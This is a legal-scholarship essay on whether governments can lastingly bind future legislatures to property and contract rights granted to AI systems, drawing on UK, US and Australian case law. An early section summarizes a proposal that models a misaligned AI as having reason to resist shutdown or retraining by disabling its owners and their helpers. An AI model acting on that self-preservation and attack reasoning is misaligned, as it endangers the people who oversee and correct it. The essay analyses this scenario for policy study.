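# Whether Governments Can Bind Future Legislatures to Honor AI Rights

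## What would be promised to AI systems, and what it means to bind a legislature

A legislature can ordinarily repeal its own laws, and so can the legislatures elected after it. This is useful in a representative government, but it is a problem when a government wants to make a promise that lasts for decades. Bondholders, railways, banks and foreign investors have all had to judge whether later governments would keep such promises. AI systems would face the same question if they were given rights to own property and make contracts, as some scholars now propose. Whether those rights could outlast the legislature that granted them is a question of constitutional law and the law of government contracts, and most of the relevant material concerns promises that governments made to people and companies.

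### The proposal

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a Virginia Law Review article by a law professor and a philosopher, offers one detailed proposal. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans on their own. Salib and Goldstein would give these systems the rights to make contracts, hold property, and bring tort claims (suits for compensation for wrongful harm), all of which corporations already have. They take no position on whether AI systems should vote, and they would withhold any right to self-improvement, reproduction, or comprehensive privacy. Their purpose is to keep humans safe, and their argument depends on how systems with goals would behave under different laws, not on whether those systems are conscious.

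Suppose an AI system has goals that differ somewhat from those of the company that owns it. The company has reason to switch it off or retrain it. A capable enough system has reason to prevent that, and to disable anyone who would come to the company's aid. Salib and Goldstein base their argument on modeling this standoff as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

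Repeated trade changes the payoffs. A single exchange, such as computing time for a vaccine, is worth only 3 to each side, but the parties can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side's total passes 5,000 and peaceful trade becomes the better choice for both.

The argument therefore depends on how long the AI system expects trading to continue. If it expects a government to cancel its rights after 500 exchanges, it would gain 1,500 from trading and 5,000 from attacking, so attack is again the better move. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the figures are schematic and that discounting future gains would raise the number of exchanges needed. They also note that cooperation emerges only if nobody has fixed the number of rounds in advance. If anything, the set-up favors their conclusion, because an attacker's 5,000 replaces whatever it had already earned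 by trading. If an attacker could keep its past earnings, only future exchanges would count against attacking, and the AI system would need to expect another 1,667 of them at every point in its life.

Salib and Goldstein assume that law constrains people in the short run but can change over time, and they concede that "rights, once granted, can be abandoned." They make that concession while criticizing a different package, basic negative rights such as a right not to be deleted. They think humans would be especially tempted to withdraw those rights, since every gain to the AI system is a loss to its owner. But their assumption about legal change applies to their whole model, so it covers contract and property rights too. They also mention specific ways the rights could fail. Governments could expropriate what AI systems earned from their bargains, or future governments could tax AI systems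 so heavily that the rights became trivial. They expect that after a disaster caused by AI systems, people would unite against the systems and the rights would probably not prevent it. Their main reply is that humans would lose by ending the trade, which is an argument about incentives and doesn't settle what legal form the promise would take.

The form of the promise matters because contracts in the model depend on a court to enforce them. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5. With a court, the seller sues, the buyer has to pay expectation damages (money that puts the injured party where performance would have put it) plus some costs, and the buyer's payoff drops to 2. Honest payment is worth 3, so the buyer pays. This assumes that the buyer cannot change the law the court applies, but a legislature can. If it can cancel both the debt and the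 seller's right to sue, its payoff from breaking the bargain returns to 5, so the contract does not commit it to paying.

Salib and Goldstein come close to this point when they explain why humans and AI systems could not simply sign a non-aggression treaty. No party can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the institutions that enforce its promises, and after a successful attack no court would remain. A government, however, can break its promise by passing a new statute while the courts stay open, and the judges will apply that statute.

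AI systems currently have no rights that anyone could take away. Companies own them as they own other software, and the systems themselves own nothing. Someone who makes a deal with an AI system can break it without penalty. The system's owner can take the proceeds of any completed deal, forbid the next one, and delete the system if it does not comply. Salib gave an example in an interview with Filan, in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. Suppose the head of an AI company empties a cryptocurrency wallet that one of its models has been using. Salib said that the law does not forbid this and that, by default, the coins already belonged to the company.

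A grant of contract rights to AI systems has to include property rights too. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024), an earlier summary of the proposal, argues that AI systems' contracts would be worthless if the systems could not keep the benefits of their bargains. A legislature that wanted to make a lasting promise to an AI system would therefore have to make the system capable of owning property, which no existing rule does, and stop later legislatures from taking away either the property or the capacity to own it.

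### The rule against binding successors

As a general rule, one legislature cannot bind the next. The English jurist William Blackstone gave the classic statement in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765): "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." By "derogatory" he meant acts that try to reduce what a later parliament may do. He reasoned that Parliament has no superior, and that an earlier parliament would be superior to a later one if it could bind it.

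Blackstone's example was a statute of 1495, under Henry VII, which promised that nobody who served the king actually on the throne would suffer attainder of treason for it, whether by act of Parliament or otherwise. An attainted person lost his property and usually his life, and Parliament could attaint someone by passing a statute against him by name. Blackstone thought the 1495 act was good in ordinary treason trials but gave no protection against a later parliament that passed its own attainder.

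American legislatures act under written constitutions, so they are not sovereign in Blackstone's sense. Within those limits, however, each has the same lawmaking power as the one before it. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted this principle for general legislation in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but held that Georgia could not undo a completed grant of land.

A plainer application is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932). Congress had authorized the creation of Rock Creek Park in Washington and declared the land "perpetually dedicated and set apart as a public park." A later Congress directed the commissioners who ran the city to build a fire engine house inside the park. Owners of neighboring land objected, claiming a right similar to an easement, which is a landowner's right over someone else's land. The Court ruled against them because the word "perpetually" expressed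 only the will of one Congress and did not limit the power of a later one. It also found that the neighbors had no property right in keeping the park as it was, even though the park had made their land more valuable.

A constitutional amendment stands above ordinary statutes, which is why the question here is what anything less can do.

The rule also concerns only the power to legislate, and leaves open what a government may owe to someone injured by the new legislation. The neighbors of Rock Creek Park had paid for their own land, but the government had not signed an agreement with them to leave the park alone. A party that has a signed agreement and has already delivered its side of the bargain has a stronger claim. A hypothetical case like this makes it possible to compare the legal forms one by one.

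### The sample grant

Suppose an AI system has already delivered a drug design, and in return a legislature passes an act and signs an agreement with it in year 0. The act and the agreement let the system hold $100 million in bonds and contracts that supply it with processing time, free from seizure and special taxes for 30 years. A special tax is one aimed at AI systems or at this holding, so raising a tax that everybody pays would not break the promise.

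In year 6 an election brings in a new legislature, which does one of three things:

- It seizes the holdings.
- It imposes a special levy of 8 million dollars a year.
- It declares that AI systems cannot own property.

Salib and Goldstein anticipate all of these in general terms, as expropriation, ruinous taxation and the abandonment of rights already granted. The AI system cannot retaliate within the bargain, because it handed over the drug design before year 6 and cannot take it back. In the model of trade without courts, a party is worst off when it has performed its side and received nothing, as the AI system has here.

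The levy would total 192 million dollars over the remaining 24 years, although it looks the mildest of the three. If the whole holding earned 5 percent a year, it would bring in 5 million dollars in the first year of the levy and pay out 8 million, and the shortfall would grow as the capital shrank. The money would run out after about 20 years, some four years before the promise expired. A legislature that wanted to avoid an open seizure could therefore achieve nearly the same result through taxation. A promise that prevents confiscation but allows special taxes is worth much less than it appears to be.

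The legislature in the example might be the UK Parliament, a US state legislature, or Congress, and the same agreement has different legal effects in each case.

### Three senses of "binding"

To say that the year 0 agreement binds the legislature of year 6 can mean any of three things.

Binding by invalidity means a court refuses to apply the later law that breaks the promise. If the new legislature voted to seize the holdings, the court would treat the seizure act as having no effect, and the AI system would keep its bonds and computing contracts.

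Binding by procedure means that a later law is valid only if the legislature passes it in a special way, such as by a supermajority or in express words. Suppose the act of year 0 required a two-thirds vote for any repeal. A seizure supported by 55 percent of the votes would be invalid. With 70 percent it would be valid, and the government would owe nothing if procedure were the only constraint.

Binding by payment means that the later law is valid but the government owes money for breaking the promise. If that law seizes an AI system's bonds, the system loses them but has a claim for their value.

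To entrench a law is to make it impossible for a later legislature to repeal, or harder to repeal than an ordinary law. A legislature can entrench a promise by making any repeal invalid or by requiring a special procedure for repeal. Requiring payment upon repeal does not entrench the promise, because a later legislature can still repeal it by a simple majority if it is willing to pay.

Much of the disagreement over whether governments can bind themselves comes from people using "bind" in different senses, and both sides can be right about the same government. Blackstone held that no parliament can bind its successor, meaning that it cannot make a successor's contrary laws invalid. But governments sell 30-year bonds every week, and each sale binds later governments in the sense that they owe the debt. Investors lend because they rely on that debt, and they would be content with money.

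Proposals for AI rights divide in the same way. In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Sekatskaya (2026) argues for a social contract between humans and AI systems, under which an AI system would own its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist. She wants these property rights to be "unalienable", like a person's right to bodily integrity. She almost certainly means that a law violating them would be invalid, since a legislature that deleted the system and paid compensation would not have honored them. She leaves the precise legal terms to later work. For Salib and Goldstein, damages are enough, at least by the logic of their model, in which parties keep a contract because they would lose more than they gain by breaching it. They already concede that a legislature can change its mind, so a critic who cited the U.S.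 Supreme Court's ruling on Rock Creek Park against them would still have to show that it can do so without paying damages.

These distinctions don't settle the whole dispute. Two people can agree that payment is the only relevant sense of "bind" and still disagree about whether a debt restrains a legislature that can easily afford it, or one that might decline to pay. How good a substitute money is also depends on which of the three things the new legislature does.

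Binding by payment works almost as well as invalidity against the levy. The government collects 8 million dollars a year and owes about 8 million a year in damages, so the levy's only effects are delay and the cost of suing. Binding by payment also works well against the seizure of the bonds, because anyone with money can replace them. It works less well against the seizure of the computing contracts if processing time has become scarce by year 6 and no supplier will sell more at the old price.

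The declaration that AI systems cannot own property is an exclusion law, a statute declaring that AI systems cannot be legal persons or hold rights. It creates a different problem because damages are themselves property, and somebody has to sue for them. If the declaration is valid, a court might agree that the government broke its agreement and owes 100 million dollars, but still have no claimant who can legally receive the money.

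## Parliamentary sovereignty and statutes that try to resist repeal

If the sample grant were a UK statute, the legislature of year 6 would have very wide legal power to undo it. Parliamentary sovereignty is the rule that a parliament can make or unmake any law, so no earlier statute limits it. The Oxford lawyer A. V. Dicey gave the doctrine its standard form in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). He defined Parliament as the monarch, the House of Lords and the House of Commons acting together, and held that no court has a right to set aside what they enact.

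One of Dicey's examples dates from 1778, when Parliament, hoping to end the American war, declared that it would no longer tax the colonies in North America and the West Indies to raise revenue. Dicey thought it would be very unwise to go back on this, but he wrote that if Parliament taxed Canada or New Zealand tomorrow, the tax would be legally valid.

If Parliament can make any law, it should be able to make one that limits future parliaments, but those parliaments would then be unable to make some laws. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart compared this puzzle in *The Concept of Law* (1961) to the old question of whether an all-powerful God could limit his own power. He distinguished "continuing" sovereignty, under which every parliament has the same full power and none can reduce it, from "self-embracing" sovereignty, under which a parliament can permanently reduce that power. Both ideas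 are logically coherent, so Hart thought the answer depended on which rule a country's judges and officials actually accept. He thought those in Britain accepted continuing sovereignty. Evidence for this view had to come from how courts respond when Parliament tries to protect a statute from its successors.

### A property guarantee that failed

The UK Parliament's *Acquisition of Land (Assessment of Compensation) Act 1919* set rules for valuing land that public authorities bought compulsorily. Under section 7(1), any act authorizing such a purchase was to "have effect subject to this Act," and inconsistent provisions "shall cease to have or shall not have effect." Landowners later argued that the words "shall not have effect" covered statutes passed after the 1919 Act.

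Parliament then passed the Housing Act 1925, which set less generous terms for slum clearance. Owners received the value of the cleared site and nothing for the buildings. In *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation* (1932), owners claimed compensation under the 1919 rules instead. Mr Justice Avory rejected the idea that an act could stop future acts from interfering with it. He applied implied repeal, the rule that a later statute overrides an earlier inconsistent one even without mentioning it.

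The argument arose again two years later in a case about leases in Stepney, in the East End of London. According to *Ellen Street Estates Ltd v Minister of Health* (2014), a post on the London Law Map blog, a Mr Lithman held the leases, and the minister wanted the properties because the crowded streets endangered health. The Court of Appeal applied the 1925 act again. Lord Justice Scrutton said that Parliament can alter an earlier act by expressly repealing it or by enacting a clearly inconsistent one. Lord Justice Maugham added that Parliament cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation."

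The guarantee failed because it was a statute like any other, and the judges only had to determine which statute came later. The owners had no separate agreement with the government to rely on. The 1919 act tried to bind later Parliaments by setting the price for taking land, not by forbidding it, and the later Parliament lowered the price. A clause in the sample grant promising $100 million in compensation for any seizure would be just as vulnerable, because an act passed in year 6 could replace that figure with $1 million.

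Maugham's remark went beyond what the case required. The 1919 act did not require a special procedure for its repeal, such as a referendum or a larger majority, so the court did not have to decide whether such a procedure would work.

### Statutes that only express words can repeal

The courts later developed a weaker kind of protection. In July 2000, a council officer in Sunderland bought bananas from Steven Thoburn, a greengrocer whose scales showed only pounds and ounces. Ministers had banned trading with such scales, using powers under the European Communities Act 1972, which brought European Community law into UK law. The Weights and Measures Act 1985 had originally allowed traders to use either metric or imperial units, and Thoburn's lawyer argued that this later act had impliedly repealed the ministers' power to remove that choice.

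In *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), the Queen's Bench Division rejected the argument that the Weights and Measures Act 1985 had impliedly repealed part of the European Communities Act 1972. Lord Justice Laws found no inconsistency between the two acts, because Parliament can give ministers a power to amend future statutes. In case he was wrong, he added that "constitutional" statutes are immune from implied repeal. He defined these as statutes that shape the legal relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or that enlarge or reduce fundamental constitutional rights. His examples included Magna Carta, the Bill of Rights, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 act. To repeal such a statute, Parliament must use express words, or words so specific that nobody could doubt that it meant to.

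The rule that only express words can repeal a constitutional statute looks like a way to bind later Parliaments by procedure, but Parliament does not control it. Lord Justice Laws said that Parliament cannot stipulate against either implied or express repeal, and cannot dictate the "manner and form" of later legislation. The rule came from the common law, which judges develop case by case. So a drafter could not make an act constitutional by writing into it that only express words would repeal it, although the wording might influence a judge deciding what kind of statute it was.

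Laws's idea gained some support in 2014, when the Supreme Court decided a case about HS2, a planned high-speed railway. The judgment includes a list of constitutional instruments much like his. Lord Neuberger and Lord Mance called his discussion "penetrating" but reached no final view on it. They also pointed out that he had dealt with a conflict between a constitutional statute and a later ordinary one, and that a conflict between two constitutional instruments would raise further questions.

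That kind of conflict reached the UK Supreme Court nine years later, in *James Hugh Allister and others* (2023). The Northern Ireland Protocol, part of the UK's withdrawal agreement with the European Union, imposed customs duties on some goods entering Northern Ireland from Great Britain. The challengers relied on the Acts of Union 1800, which put the people of Great Britain and Ireland "on the same footing" in trade. Parliament had given effect to the Protocol through an amended 2018 act, which requires "every enactment" to be read subject to the withdrawal agreement. That provision does not mention the Acts of Union, and the challengers argued that such general words could not override a constitutional statute.

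The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge. It called the debate about constitutional statutes "academic" because Parliament had expressly said what should happen if the Protocol conflicted with any other enactment. The Acts of Union stayed in force, but the Protocol prevailed wherever the two conflicted. The court did not overrule *Thoburn*, but it accepted a general phrase as sufficiently express, although the challengers had argued for something more specific.

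In his commentary *Re Allister*, the Oxford law lecturer Majewski (2023) argues that the judgment leaves almost no role for the doctrine of constitutional statutes. He thinks "every enactment" could have been read as excluding acts of fundamental constitutional importance, so the debate was academic only if implied repeal was never in question. In his view, a "subject to" clause ranks other rules. If one statute requires equal trade and another requires customs duties, they conflict. A third provision, stating that the duties prevail, conflicts with neither. It determines which one the judge applies, so no later statute on trade can impliedly repeal it. Majewski thinks this also explains, without a special class of statutes, why European Community law prevailed over a later UK shipping act in the 1990 *Factortame* case.

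The 1919 act is a problem for this explanation because it also contained a "subject to" clause. If such a clause cannot conflict with a later act, the owners in Liverpool and Stepney should have won. One possible distinction is that Parliament referred explicitly to future legislation in the 1972 act ("passed or to be passed") and the 2018 act ("whenever passed or made"), whereas in 1919 it left this to be inferred. Another is that judges give effect to these clauses when the subject is important enough, but that would be very close to the doctrine Majewski thinks redundant. A drafter could not safely rely on either distinction to protect a single commercial bargain.

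Scholars disagree about what remains of the doctrine. A commentary from the DCU Brexit Institute (2023) suggests that *Allister* may mark a return to how judges read statutes before 1972. *Constitutional Statutes*, an article on the doctrine's roots, argues that judges, legislators and ministers have all accepted it, which on Hart's view would be the right kind of evidence that it is law. Even if they have, the protection is modest, because Parliament can still repeal any statute by stating that it is doing so.

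### Manner and form

A more ambitious theory would let Parliament bind its successors by procedure, requiring a special majority or a referendum to repeal a statute. Judges need a rule for recognizing acts of Parliament, and Ivor Jennings argued in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933) that Parliament can change this rule as it can change any other law. On this view, if Parliament required a referendum before the repeal of some statute, a repeal without one would not count as an act of Parliament, and a court could ignore it. Later parliaments would keep the power to repeal the statute, but would have to use it in the required manner and form.

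The best-known example comes from New South Wales. In 1929 its legislature provided that no bill to abolish its upper house could go for royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. Repealing this requirement also needed a referendum, so that a later majority could not remove it first. Labor won the next election, and in 1930 both houses passed one bill to repeal the requirement and another to abolish the upper house, without holding a referendum on either. Members of the upper house sued, in a case known as *Trethowan* after one of them. The High Court of Australia (1931) ruled in their favor by three to two, and the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal, agreed in 1932.

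The New South Wales legislature was subordinate to the Westminster Parliament, whose Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865 let colonial legislatures change their own constitutions only in the manner and form the law required at the time. The referendum requirement was part of that law, so the bills needed a referendum. But some of what two of the judges said might also apply to Westminster. Mr Justice Rich reasoned that the voters had become part of the legislature for this purpose. Mr Justice Dixon considered a similar requirement in a UK act and thought courts might have to ask whether the body that repealed it was the one that now held the power to do so.

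South Africa's highest court went further in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* (1952). The country's founding statute, another Westminster act, protected the voting rights of Coloured (mixed-race) citizens in the Cape. Removing those rights required a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1951 the government put these voters on a separate roll through an act that each house passed separately by an ordinary majority. South Africa was by then independent and its parliament was no longer subordinate to Westminster, but the court still held the act invalid. It reasoned that the founding statute defined the South African parliament, and that two houses voting separately did not meet that definition for this purpose.

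The victory did not last, because in 1955 the government used ordinary legislation to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89 and filled most of the seats with its supporters. This gave it the two-thirds majority it needed, and in 1956 it removed the voters from the common roll. The voters challenged this in court and lost. A two-thirds requirement is weak if an ordinary majority can change who sits in the legislature.

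Scholars dispute whether any of this applies at Westminster. No statute gave the UK Parliament its sovereignty, so no higher law lays down how it must legislate. H. W. R. Wade argued in "The Basis of Legal Sovereignty" (1955) that judges obey acts of Parliament because of a settled political fact that Parliament cannot alter by statute. If he is right, cases about colonial legislatures are weak evidence about Westminster. Followers of Jennings answer that judges made the rule and could come to accept a different one.

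The leading modern remarks come from the House of Lords' *Jackson and others (Appellants) v. Her Majesty's Attorney General (Respondent)* (2005), a challenge to the ban on hunting with dogs. The Commons had passed the ban without the Lords' consent, under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, and nine judges upheld it. Lord Steyn wrote that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both houses for particular purposes, and that nobody could then disregard that requirement. Baroness Hale thought that if Parliament could make legislating easier, by removing the need for the Lords' consent, it might well be able to make it harder too, but she left the question open. Lord Hope thought parliamentary sovereignty was no longer absolute, but he also repeated the rule that no parliament can bind its successors.

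*Revisiting the ‘Manner and Form’ Theory of Parliamentary Sovereignty* argues that a majority of the judges accepted the theory, explicitly or implicitly. But the case did not require them to decide it, because the Parliament Acts offer an easier route for legislation and leave the ordinary one open. Whether a UK court would strike down an act that both houses had passed and the monarch had approved remains untested. The public lawyer Ian Loveland wrote an imaginary Supreme Court judgment to show how one could. In his scenario, a government facing defeat entrenches the UK's withdrawal from the European Union, and the court upholds the entrenchment against a later ordinary act. The Institute for Government (2023) takes the more conventional view that genuine entrenchment would need a constitution made by some process other than ordinary legislation, perhaps with a referendum.

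A court would also have trouble finding out how Parliament had voted. In the HS2 case, Neuberger and Mance quoted a judge of 1842 who said that a court can look only at the official roll. If the roll records that both houses passed a bill and the monarch assented, judges may not inquire into how it went through Parliament. The Bill of Rights also forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. A drafter might avoid this problem by requiring the Speaker of the Commons to certify the majority on the bill itself, much as the Speaker certifies bills under the Parliament Acts, so that judges could look for the certificate without counting votes.

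### New Zealand's water clause

New Zealand also has a sovereign parliament and no single written constitution that ranks above its statutes. In *Constitutional Statutes and Implied Repeal*, Prebble doubts whether *Thoburn* can apply there directly, since it is unclear whether any New Zealand statutes count as "constitutional." New Zealand has traditionally protected a few electoral rules with a manner-and-form requirement, under which Parliament can change them only with the support of 75 percent of its members or approval in a referendum. Parliament did not protect the requirement itself, so in principle a simple majority could repeal it first, though the parties have respected it.

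In November 2022, New Zealand's Parliament was debating a bill to move water services from local councils to four large public entities. The Green Party proposed a clause requiring the votes of 60 percent of members, or a referendum, to end public ownership of the water assets. Under the House's rules, an entrenching clause must win the same majority it would impose on later parliaments. Labour and the Greens together held slightly more than 60 percent of the seats, and they voted the clause through under urgency, a procedure for passing bills quickly.

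Constitutional lawyers objected publicly. Parliament had reserved entrenchment for election rules, and this clause would have extended it to an ordinary policy dispute. Any later government with enough votes could have protected its own program in the same way. In early December the government withdrew its support, and Parliament sent the bill back to committee and removed the clause before passing it, so no court had to decide whether the clause was binding. The government lost the 2023 election, and in February 2024 its successor repealed the whole water scheme by an ordinary act. The 60 percent clause would not have prevented most of that repeal, because it protected public ownership and not the new entities.

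### The sample grant as a UK act

No court has applied these doctrines to a promise made to an AI system, so what follows is an inference from the cases about land, trade and voting.

Suppose first that the act of year 0 declares that Parliament shall never repeal it. The clause would not bind in any of the three senses. The legislature of year 6 could pass the seizure, the levy or the exclusion law without mentioning the grant, because, as in *Ellen Street*, a clear inconsistency would be enough to override it. The clause might embarrass the government, but a judge would give it no legal force.

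Suppose the act provides that only express words can repeal it. At most, this binds later Parliaments by procedure, in the mildest form. On Laws's view, the clause could not do even that by itself, and the AI system would have to persuade a court that the act was a constitutional statute. A general law giving all AI systems legal capacity might qualify, since it would define a class of rights holders against the state. A 30-year exemption for one holding of bonds and computing contracts looks much more like a commercial privilege. The clause would help most against a loosely drafted levy. If Parliament taxed "all investment income" at a special rate for certain holders and left it unclear whether they included AI systems, a court could read the tax as leaving the grant intact. The clause would help very little against a seizure act that identified the property. An exclusion law would also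 be hard to read narrowly, and after *Allister* its drafter could probably settle the matter by adding one sentence saying that every other enactment has effect subject to it.

A clause requiring a two-thirds majority for repeal might bind later Parliaments by procedure much more strongly, but only if a UK court accepted the manner-and-form theory. Two thirds of the 650-seat House of Commons is 434 votes. Labour won 411 seats in its 2024 landslide, so it could not have repealed the grant of rights alone. If the court instead followed *Ellen Street* and *Thoburn*, a simple majority could repeal the grant.

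The clause would also have to restrict its own amendment or repeal, as the referendum requirement in New South Wales did. Parliament left this gap in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, under which the Commons could call an early election by a two-thirds vote. When the government failed to get two thirds in October 2019, Parliament set an election date by passing an ordinary act, because the 2011 act did not require a special majority for that. A careful drafter would therefore extend the two-thirds requirement to any act that taxed the holding, removed the AI system's capacity to own it, or changed the requirement itself. The AI system would have to seek compensation outside the clause, under either the property guarantee of the European Convention on Human Rights or the agreement that the government signed alongside the act.

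## Government contracts under a sovereign parliament

The sample grant includes a signed agreement as well as an act, and the agreement gives the AI system an argument that the landowners of Liverpool and Stepney did not have. The AI system gave a drug design in exchange for what it was promised. If it can sue at all, it can ask for expectation damages, as any unpaid supplier could, without claiming that the new act is invalid.

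Ministers could answer a claim for damages by arguing that their predecessors had no power to make the promise, so there was never a contract to break. Alternatively, Parliament could pass an act cancelling both the contract and the claim. The ministers' argument has become weaker over the past century, but Parliament's power to cancel is nearly as strong as it was in Dicey's time.

### Promises that ministers cannot make

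I-CONnect's *Fetters on Prerogative Powers*, a post on a constitutional law blog, describes *The Amphitrite* (1921), a case named after a Swedish shipping company. During the First World War, the British government assured the company that one of its ships could leave a British port if it landed a cargo there. The government then refused to let the ship go, and the company sued for breach of contract.

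Mr Justice Rowlatt ruled for the government. He accepted that the Crown, meaning the government as a legal person, can bind itself by a commercial contract, but held that it cannot "fetter its future executive action," which has to depend on what the community needs when the time comes. He compared the shipowners to civil servants, whom the Crown could at that time dismiss at will.

The decision has had many critics. Rowlatt gave no test for telling a commercial contract from any other kind, and the shipowners had delivered a cargo in return for a promise. In *Robertson v Minister of Pensions* (1949), Mr Justice Denning said the government could plead necessity only if the contract itself, properly read, allowed it to. He explained the Swedish case as one where the government had only stated its intentions. Critics also object that Rowlatt did not distinguish between making the government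 perform a contract and making it pay for breaking one. A government at war may have good reason to keep a ship in port, but having to pay the owner afterwards would hardly stop it from doing so. I-CONnect notes that British and Canadian courts have since taken different approaches to whether the Crown can fetter its prerogative powers, the powers it holds without a statute.

Courts apply a similar rule to statutory powers. In 1919 the High Court of Australia ruled on a deal about land that the government had taken for a public park. A company that was owed compensation for the land had agreed to accept the proceeds of an auction instead, once the land was no longer a park. The court held the deal invalid, partly because the relevant act did not authorize a minister to restrict a discretion in advance. The House of Lords was more lenient in *Birkdale District Electric Supply Co. Ltd v The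 Corporation of Southport* (1926), where an electricity supplier had agreed to limit its prices. Lord Birkenhead repeated the rule that a public body cannot contract out of powers it holds for public purposes, but the Lords upheld the agreement because the power to set prices served a commercial purpose.

If ministers had signed the sample grant on their own authority, these cases would leave part of it open to legal challenge. Buying a drug design is a commercial transaction, but a promise not to tax or confiscate limits the use of public power. The act of year 0 is therefore useful, even though a later act can repeal it, because it gave the agreement Parliament's approval. The ministers of year 6 could not disown the agreement as beyond their predecessors' powers, and would need a new act to escape it.

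A promise by ministers never to introduce such an act would probably add no legal protection. In *The Quebec Skating Club v. Her Majesty the Queen* (1893), the Exchequer Court of Canada held that a cabinet order pledging the government to promote legislation was not a contract, so the Crown owed no damages for breaking it. A pledge not to promote legislation seems no more binding.

### Burmah Oil and the War Damage Act

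In 1942, as the Japanese army advanced through Burma, British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations so that the enemy could not use them. The owners sued the government in Scotland. In April 1964 the House of Lords, then the final court of appeal, held by three to two that the Crown had acted lawfully but still had to pay compensation, with the amount to be decided later.

No court ever set the amount, because the UK Parliament's *War Damage Act 1965* abolished the common law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damaged or destroyed in war, "whether before or after the passing of this Act." Another clause required courts to dismiss pending actions, as Dickson notes in the newspaper article *Robert Dickson reveals how retrospective legislation arose from the Burma conflict*.

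In Hansard's *War Damage Bill*, part of the official record of parliamentary debates, the Treasury minister Niall MacDermot said the bill would restore the law to what people had generally thought it was. About 12 pending cases would be decided on that basis. In the Lords, the international lawyer Lord McNair accused the government of trying to discredit the judgment "by counting judicial heads," though the minister he was criticizing denied it (Hansard). The Lords passed amendments to remove the bill's retrospective effect, and MacDermot asked the Commons to reject them. He argued that they would let 12 companies pursue full compensation when nobody else who had suffered war damage could (Hansard, 1965). The retrospective clause stayed in the act.

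The oil companies had no contract with the government. MacDermot's appeal to fairness would be less persuasive against a supplier the government had not yet paid, but at Westminster this is only a political difference. Parliament can cancel a contractual debt as readily as it cancelled the oil companies' claims after the country's highest court had ruled in their favor.

### Australian agreements with the force of law

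Australian states have tried to give investors more protection than an ordinary contract provides. A state signs an agreement with a mining company or a developer, and its parliament then passes an act that sets out the agreement in a schedule and gives it priority over other laws. State parliaments are not fully sovereign, because the federal constitution limits them, but it does not require them to pay for property they take, as it does the federal parliament.

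In Queensland, *The Commonwealth Aluminium Corporation Pty. Limited Agreement Act of 1957* authorized the premier to sign an agreement with a bauxite mining company usually called Comalco. Section 3 gave the agreement the force of law, as if it were part of the act. Section 4 provided that the parties could vary the agreement only by consent and that any other alteration was void. In 1974 Queensland passed an act that allowed it to raise royalties despite the agreement, and Comalco went to court.

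Comalco lost in 1976 by two votes to one, and each judge took a different approach. Justice Edelman described their opinions in the High Court of Australia's *Mineralogy Pty Ltd v Western Australia* (2021). Justice Wanstall thought section 4 was an attempt to give away legislative power, which the parliament could not do. Justice Dunn thought the 1957 act merely removed legal obstacles to an ordinary contract, so the agreement had never become part of the law. Justice Hoare, who dissented, read section 3 literally and reasoned that if the agreement had become an act of parliament, section 4 set out the only way to amend that act. Dunn's reading is hard to reconcile with the words of section 3, as Edelman acknowledged by citing a scholar who called it questionable.

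In a 1980 case about a property development in South Australia, the developer, West Lakes Ltd, argued that the state's parliament could vary the development agreement only with the parties' consent. Chief Justice King replied that such a requirement would partly renounce the legislature's power to make laws rather than regulate how it made them, so it was not a manner-and-form rule. The referendum requirement in New South Wales was different because it involved the voters whom the legislature represents, whereas a property developer has no place in the legislative structure.

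King's reasoning would defeat a clause in the sample grant requiring the AI system's consent to any repeal. A judge who accepted the manner-and-form theory could uphold a two-thirds requirement and still refuse to give a private party a veto over legislation.

### Mineralogy v Western Australia

Mineralogy is a company controlled by the Australian businessman Clive Palmer. In 2001 it signed an agreement with Western Australia about iron ore projects in the Pilbara region, and the state's parliament ratified the agreement in 2002. Under the agreement, the minister could approve Mineralogy's project proposals, defer a decision on them or impose conditions, but could not reject them.

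In 2012 Mineralogy and a related company submitted a proposal for a mine called Balmoral South. The government claimed the documents did not count as a proposal. An arbitral award in 2014 found that they did, and the premier then attached 46 conditions to the project. A second award, in 2019, allowed the companies to pursue damages. Bar News' *Termination of Clive Palmer’s multi-billion dollar claim against Western Australia* reports that the government put the claims at just under A$30 billion. According to the law firm Ashurst, this was roughly the state's annual budget.

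The damages hearing was due in November 2020. On August 11 the government introduced a bill to stop it, and by August 13 both houses had passed the bill and the governor had signed it. The state's lawyer described the act's provisions as "cascading layers of protection." They terminated the arbitration and declared that the two earlier awards had never had any effect. They also declared that the state had no liability, barred lawsuits, and prohibited payment from state funds. If the companies recovered money anyway, they and Palmer would have to reimburse the state.

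The companies challenged the act, and the High Court ruled against them unanimously in October 2021. They relied mainly on a clause that let the parties vary the agreement by consent, unless either house of parliament disallowed the change. They said this was a manner-and-form requirement that the 2020 act had ignored. The court held that the clause dealt only with changes agreed by the parties, not with how parliament makes laws. It quickly dismissed a second argument, that the rule of law or deeply rooted common law rights limited the state's power. Part of its reasoning on the rule of law appears in a companion case, *Palmer v Western Australia* (2021).

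The companies also argued that parliament had taken over the work of judges. The court replied that a legislature may change people's legal rights even during litigation over those rights, and that a harsh result does not make a law invalid. Finally, the companies argued that other Australian states had to recognize the two arbitral awards. But those states' laws allowed a court to refuse to recognize an award if the underlying arbitration agreement was invalid under the law that governed it. Western Australian law governed this agreement, and the state had just declared the agreement invalid to the extent that it supported the awards.

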